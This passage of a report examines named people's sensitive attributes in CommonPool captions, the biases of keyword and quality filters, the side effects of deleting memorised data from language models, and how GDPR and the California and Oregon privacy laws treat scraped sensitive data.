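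Deciding whether to tell the people found is harder. They can't ask for removal if they don't know about the record. But contacting them means tracking them down, and a parent or spouse could open a letter about the person's sexual orientation. For most records, it seems better to get the caption removed without contacting the person.

### Four ways to act on a record

An auditor can report a record to the website that published it or to the people who maintain the dataset. The maintainers can then delete the record, mask the name or mask the attribute. This is what each would do to the baker's record:

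| Action | Caption in the new table | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Website removes the page | unchanged | The caption, in every copy of the table |
| Delete the record | none | The web page and all older copies |
| Mask the name | "Baker [name], a Methodist, outside his shop in Tarnley" | His face, his town and the shop sign |
| Mask the attribute | "Baker Odrick Pellswain outside his shop in Tarnley" | His name and face, and a link to the picture |

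Reports don't always succeed. When someone found their own medical photographs in LAION-5B and wanted them taken down, one of the dataset's makers replied that the website was responsible, because the makers "are not hosting any of these images". LAION later agreed to remove the photographs of Brazilian children that Human Rights Watch had found. It helps to report to both the website, which controls the picture, and the dataset's maintainers, who control the caption.

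Deleting records can expose the people in them. Suppose the maintainers remove 142,000 records that link a named person to a religion, race or sexual orientation, then publish a new table. Anyone with the old table can compare the two and recover the deleted records. Masking only those captions has the same effect. The maintainers can avoid this by removing these records together with those whose image links are dead, which probably number around 2.7 billion in the full dataset.

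Masking a name leaves the rest of the caption useful for training. A model can learn as much about bakers and Methodists from "Methodist baker outside his shop" as from the original caption with his name in it. But if the maintainers mask names only in linked records, they will remove the names of some groups far more than others. Captions mention race much more often for Black people than for white people, so the people still named in the dataset would more often be white and probably more often straight.

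Masking every private person's name avoids both problems, because no masked caption stands out as sensitive. It would change many more captions, since Presidio detected a name in about one in ten. It would also miss names the software fails to detect, as well as names on shop signs or in image URLs. Even so, it is probably the best default for a dataset meant to teach models what things look like.

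### Copies, models and opt-outs

Correcting the official table does not change the copies that people already have. Of the 2.2 million downloads, half a million were in October 2024, though one user may account for many of them.

A correction does help with later downloads, because the script no longer fetches a picture once its row is gone.

Models already trained on the record are harder to correct. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, is still unreliable for deleting one person's data. Developers can instead filter a model's output, which hides the information without removing it. Hong and colleagues also suggest further training to reduce leaks, but warn that in some experiments such training made memorised examples easier to extract.

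Hugging Face, the site that distributes CommonPool, works with Spawning AI, whose tool lets people search for their own data and remove it. This puts the work on the person least likely to know about the problem. Odrick Pellswain would need to know that CommonPool exists, suspect that he is in it and find each caption about him, then do the same for every other dataset with a copy. Many of the pictures also went online years before anyone used such datasets to train image generators.

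### What deletion by keyword costs

Nobody can read 12.8 billion captions, so a maintainer might delete every caption that contains a listed word. The best-known test of this approach involves C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. Its makers removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting those words.

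For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of the dropped pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be dropped than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a sample of dropped pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

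Using a model trained on 60 million tweets, the researchers estimated that the list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misjudge longer pages, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The paper recommends against using such lists on web data.

C4's list was meant to remove obscenity, but it also removed pages about gay people. A privacy filter made from an auditor's keywords would remove much more, because "gay" and "lesbian" would themselves be on the list. It would delete every caption containing those words, even those without a person's name, such as "Gay couple at the Tarnley fair".

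Requiring a name as well reduces the loss. If 14–18% of such matches are right, as in the medical searches, the filter would delete about five or six harmless captions for each linked record. That is roughly a million captions, or less than 0.01% of CommonPool, but almost all of them would mention minorities by name.

#### Filters that contain no identity words

CommonPool's users already filter out some of these captions for other reasons. In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested a common method that keeps the 30% of records whose picture and caption match best according to CLIP. The filter excluded captions with the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" at much higher rates than captions with other identity words. It kept 61% of captions with "woman" or "women".

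The filter was designed to find accurate captions and had no list of forbidden words. It may simply favour the kinds of website where captions about other groups appear, and the study couldn't rule this out. The filter also widened a gap between the sexes. Among pictures with a single face, software labelled 42% more as male than female before filtering and 64% more afterwards.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web text that names real people, which makes their experiment closer to a search for linked records. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each and matched the names to Wikidata, a public database that records many people's sex and birthplace. They then measured the share of mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

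| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs (HateBase) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

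The word lists and the toxicity classifier removed women more often than men of the same origin, while the two quality filters removed men more often. Part of the difference comes from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women removed. But "married to" was one of the HateBase list's five most frequent matches, so a list can make serious errors if nobody reads its matches. The test covered only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry, so it is weak evidence about private citizens.

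A later study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), looked at what such filters miss by comparing four filters with three guardrails, models that check text for harmful content. The C4 word list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). These rates are high because the comparison used only sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

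Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the figure for ordinary text may be lower.

The filters also let private information through. Of the sentences that no filter had flagged, one guardrail, Llama Guard, marked thousands as unsafe, about a third of them for privacy reasons. A dataset can therefore still contain private facts about named people after the filters have removed harmless sentences about transgender people.

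### When removing some data exposes the rest

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found another side effect that removing personal data can have in language models. They inserted real email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and trained the language model GPT-2 XL further on that text. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced.

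Next they deleted those addresses from the data and trained a new model from the same starting point. The new model produced addresses that the old one had not, so they deleted these too and repeated the process. The same prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds.

The researchers also trained five models without deleting anything, and these always revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the effect. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses exposed new ones too. The newly exposed addresses were already fairly predictable to the original model, so they were probably close to being memorised from the start. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in image classifiers and called it the onion effect, because removing one layer exposes another.

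By this reasoning, deleting the 142 confirmed records could make a model more likely to reveal some of the records the audit missed. Nobody has tested this with captions, and unlike email addresses, sentences about someone's religion don't follow a few standard patterns.

The same study still supports deleting records. In one test, a model trained on all the addresses revealed 283 of them, while a model trained on half revealed only 57. Removing that much data made the model much safer overall, even if a few of the remaining people became more exposed, so a developer should repeat the extraction test after each deletion, using people whose records are still in the data.

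### European rules on sensitive data collected by accident

The GDPR prohibits processing data about someone's religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. A developer who scrapes billions of pages will collect some of this data without meaning to and can't ask everyone for consent. A strict reading of the law would make almost all large-scale scraping illegal.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, proposed a way to handle this in July 2026. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) rely on a 2019 ruling about search engines, *GC and Others* (C-136/17). The EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies to a search engine's operator, but only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a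 search result when the person concerned asks for its removal, but doesn't have to check every page on the web in advance.

According to the draft, the same reasoning can apply to a developer if four conditions are met:

1. The scraping is similar in relevant ways to what a search engine does.
2. Any sensitive data is collected only incidentally, and never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the data includes sensitive facts, and so to avoid collecting them.
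4. The developer takes measures to keep sensitive data from spreading.

The draft lists the minimum measures for the last condition. A keyword search could contribute to each of them.

| Stage | Minimum measures | Use of a keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria, filter out sensitive data and avoid certain kinds of website | Skip captions that pair a name with a listed word |
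| After collection | Delete sensitive data as soon as it is identified, or after a plausible request | Find the records to delete |
| During development | Prevent extraction, test against privacy attacks and filter outputs | Supply names for the tests and words for the filter |
| During use | Monitor outputs constantly and block any sensitive data that appears | Flag outputs for checking |

#### Whether a keyword filter would be enough

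A keyword filter alone would probably not meet these conditions. The developer must be able to show that the measures are effective, and must keep up with the state of the art. An English word list misses captions in most other languages. It also misses captions such as "Ivo Marrendale and his husband", which EU law also treats as sensitive. Language models can find many of these captions, so a regulator could reasonably ask why the developer didn't use one. The draft recommends regular expressions only for data with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers.

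To prove that a filter works, a developer needs to estimate its recall. Removing 142,000 records proves little if the filter may have missed a million. Methods for estimating missed records, such as comparing two independent searches, would therefore also be useful as legal evidence.

An audit also affects the third condition, because a developer who has read that CommonPool contains named people's religions can no longer claim not to know. But the developer can't delete those records until someone has identified them, so the audit would be most useful if the auditors gave the row numbers privately to the maintainers. Refusing to look for sensitive data would be no defence, because under the draft developers are expected to check regularly.

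The comparison with search engines can be challenged. A search engine can drop a result within days of a request, but the draft acknowledges that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. A search engine also links to the original page, where a reader can see who wrote the caption and why. However, search engines and model developers both collect pages automatically from across the web, and neither can check each page first. The draft leaves the decision to case-by-case analysis and warns that the ruling is not a general exemption.

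The draft guidelines cover private organisations that train generative models, whether they scrape the data themselves or reuse someone else's dataset. They would cover a company that trains an image generator on CommonPool. They don't deal with organisations that only compile datasets for others. CommonPool's makers fit neither description neatly, since they published a dataset but also trained CLIP models, which don't generate images.

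The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. In mid-November, its website still had only the first version, so the details may change.

#### A proposed exception for AI

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new exception in Article 9 for developing and operating AI, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal required disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place, but would have to keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

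This would be easier to satisfy than the EDPB's conditions, since a developer wouldn't have to show any similarity to a search engine. An auditor's findings would still matter, because deleting a few hundred listed rows from a table is hardly a disproportionate effort, though removing the same facts from a finished model might be. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change, and the EDPB's draft applies Article 9 without the change.

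### Facts that people have made public

Developers often argue that they may use a caption because it was already public. European and American laws treat this argument differently.

#### "Manifestly made public" in the GDPR

A developer could say that the GDPR's exception for facts people have "manifestly made public" themselves is meant for cases like that of the student at the queer event, who took part in the news article. The exception's wording doesn't limit who may use the information or why. Treating an openly gay person's own words as a secret could also seem patronising.

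Hong and colleagues reply that the exception is narrow, because it covers only what people disclose about themselves and other people write many captions. They also argue that people disclose such facts to a chosen audience, but the first point is stronger because it comes directly from the wording of the law. That wording is also hard to apply in practice, since a scraped caption such as "Ivo Marrendale, who is gay" doesn't show whether Marrendale, a friend or an enemy wrote it.

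Even if the exception applies, the developer also needs a general legal basis for using personal data. Developers usually rely on legitimate interest, which requires weighing their interests against those of the people in the data. The EDPB's draft gives an example of a text generator that would generally pass this test. It uses only freely accessible content that people have manifestly made public, and its developer limits memorisation, names the sources and helps people exercise their rights. CommonPool's makers didn't select captions this way. Under the draft, posting something online isn't consent to scraping, even on a site without a robots.txt file.

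#### "Publicly available" in California and Oregon

The American exemptions are broader. "Publicly available" information falls outside California's and Oregon's privacy acts altogether, even if it is sensitive. Such information includes anything from widely distributed media and anything a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made public. The exemption removes more protection in Oregon, where an organisation otherwise needs a person's consent before using sensitive data, than in California, where people can only limit how a business uses it.

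One argument for applying the exemption to scraped captions is that anyone can read an open news site, and it would be odd if a reader could repeat a published fact but a company couldn't store it. Search engines, archives and biographers depend on reusing public information without asking permission. A developer who collects a caption from a page with no login also has some reason to believe the caption is public.

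Hong and colleagues reject this for CommonPool. They argue that a program collecting billions of captions forms no reasonable belief about any of them, because it can't tell what the person intended. California's law also excludes information that someone shared with a restricted audience. One website that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool (some 50 million records) now shows visitors a login screen, but nobody knows whether it did when the pictures were collected. The auditors think the provision on widely distributed media was meant for journalism, not for everything a search engine can find.

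They conclude that CommonPool as a whole doesn't qualify but that some of its records probably do. They also propose amending state laws to exclude indiscriminately scraped data, which suggests that the current wording doesn't clearly exclude it.

The exemption depends on how each piece of information became public, so a developer can't claim it for a whole dataset without sorting the records. At most 37 of the 142 linked records came from sites the auditors classed as news. For many of the others, the developer would have to show that the named person had made the fact public, which is hardest for pictures from image-hosting sites.

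In any case, the acts may not cover many of those who handle the data. California's applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, such as those with more than $25 million in annual revenue. Oregon's has no revenue threshold and covers many nonprofits, but generally only if they handle the data of at least 100,000 residents in a year. A small research group could therefore publish a dataset without being bound by either act, but a large company that trains a model on it must comply with both for every record that isn't exempt.
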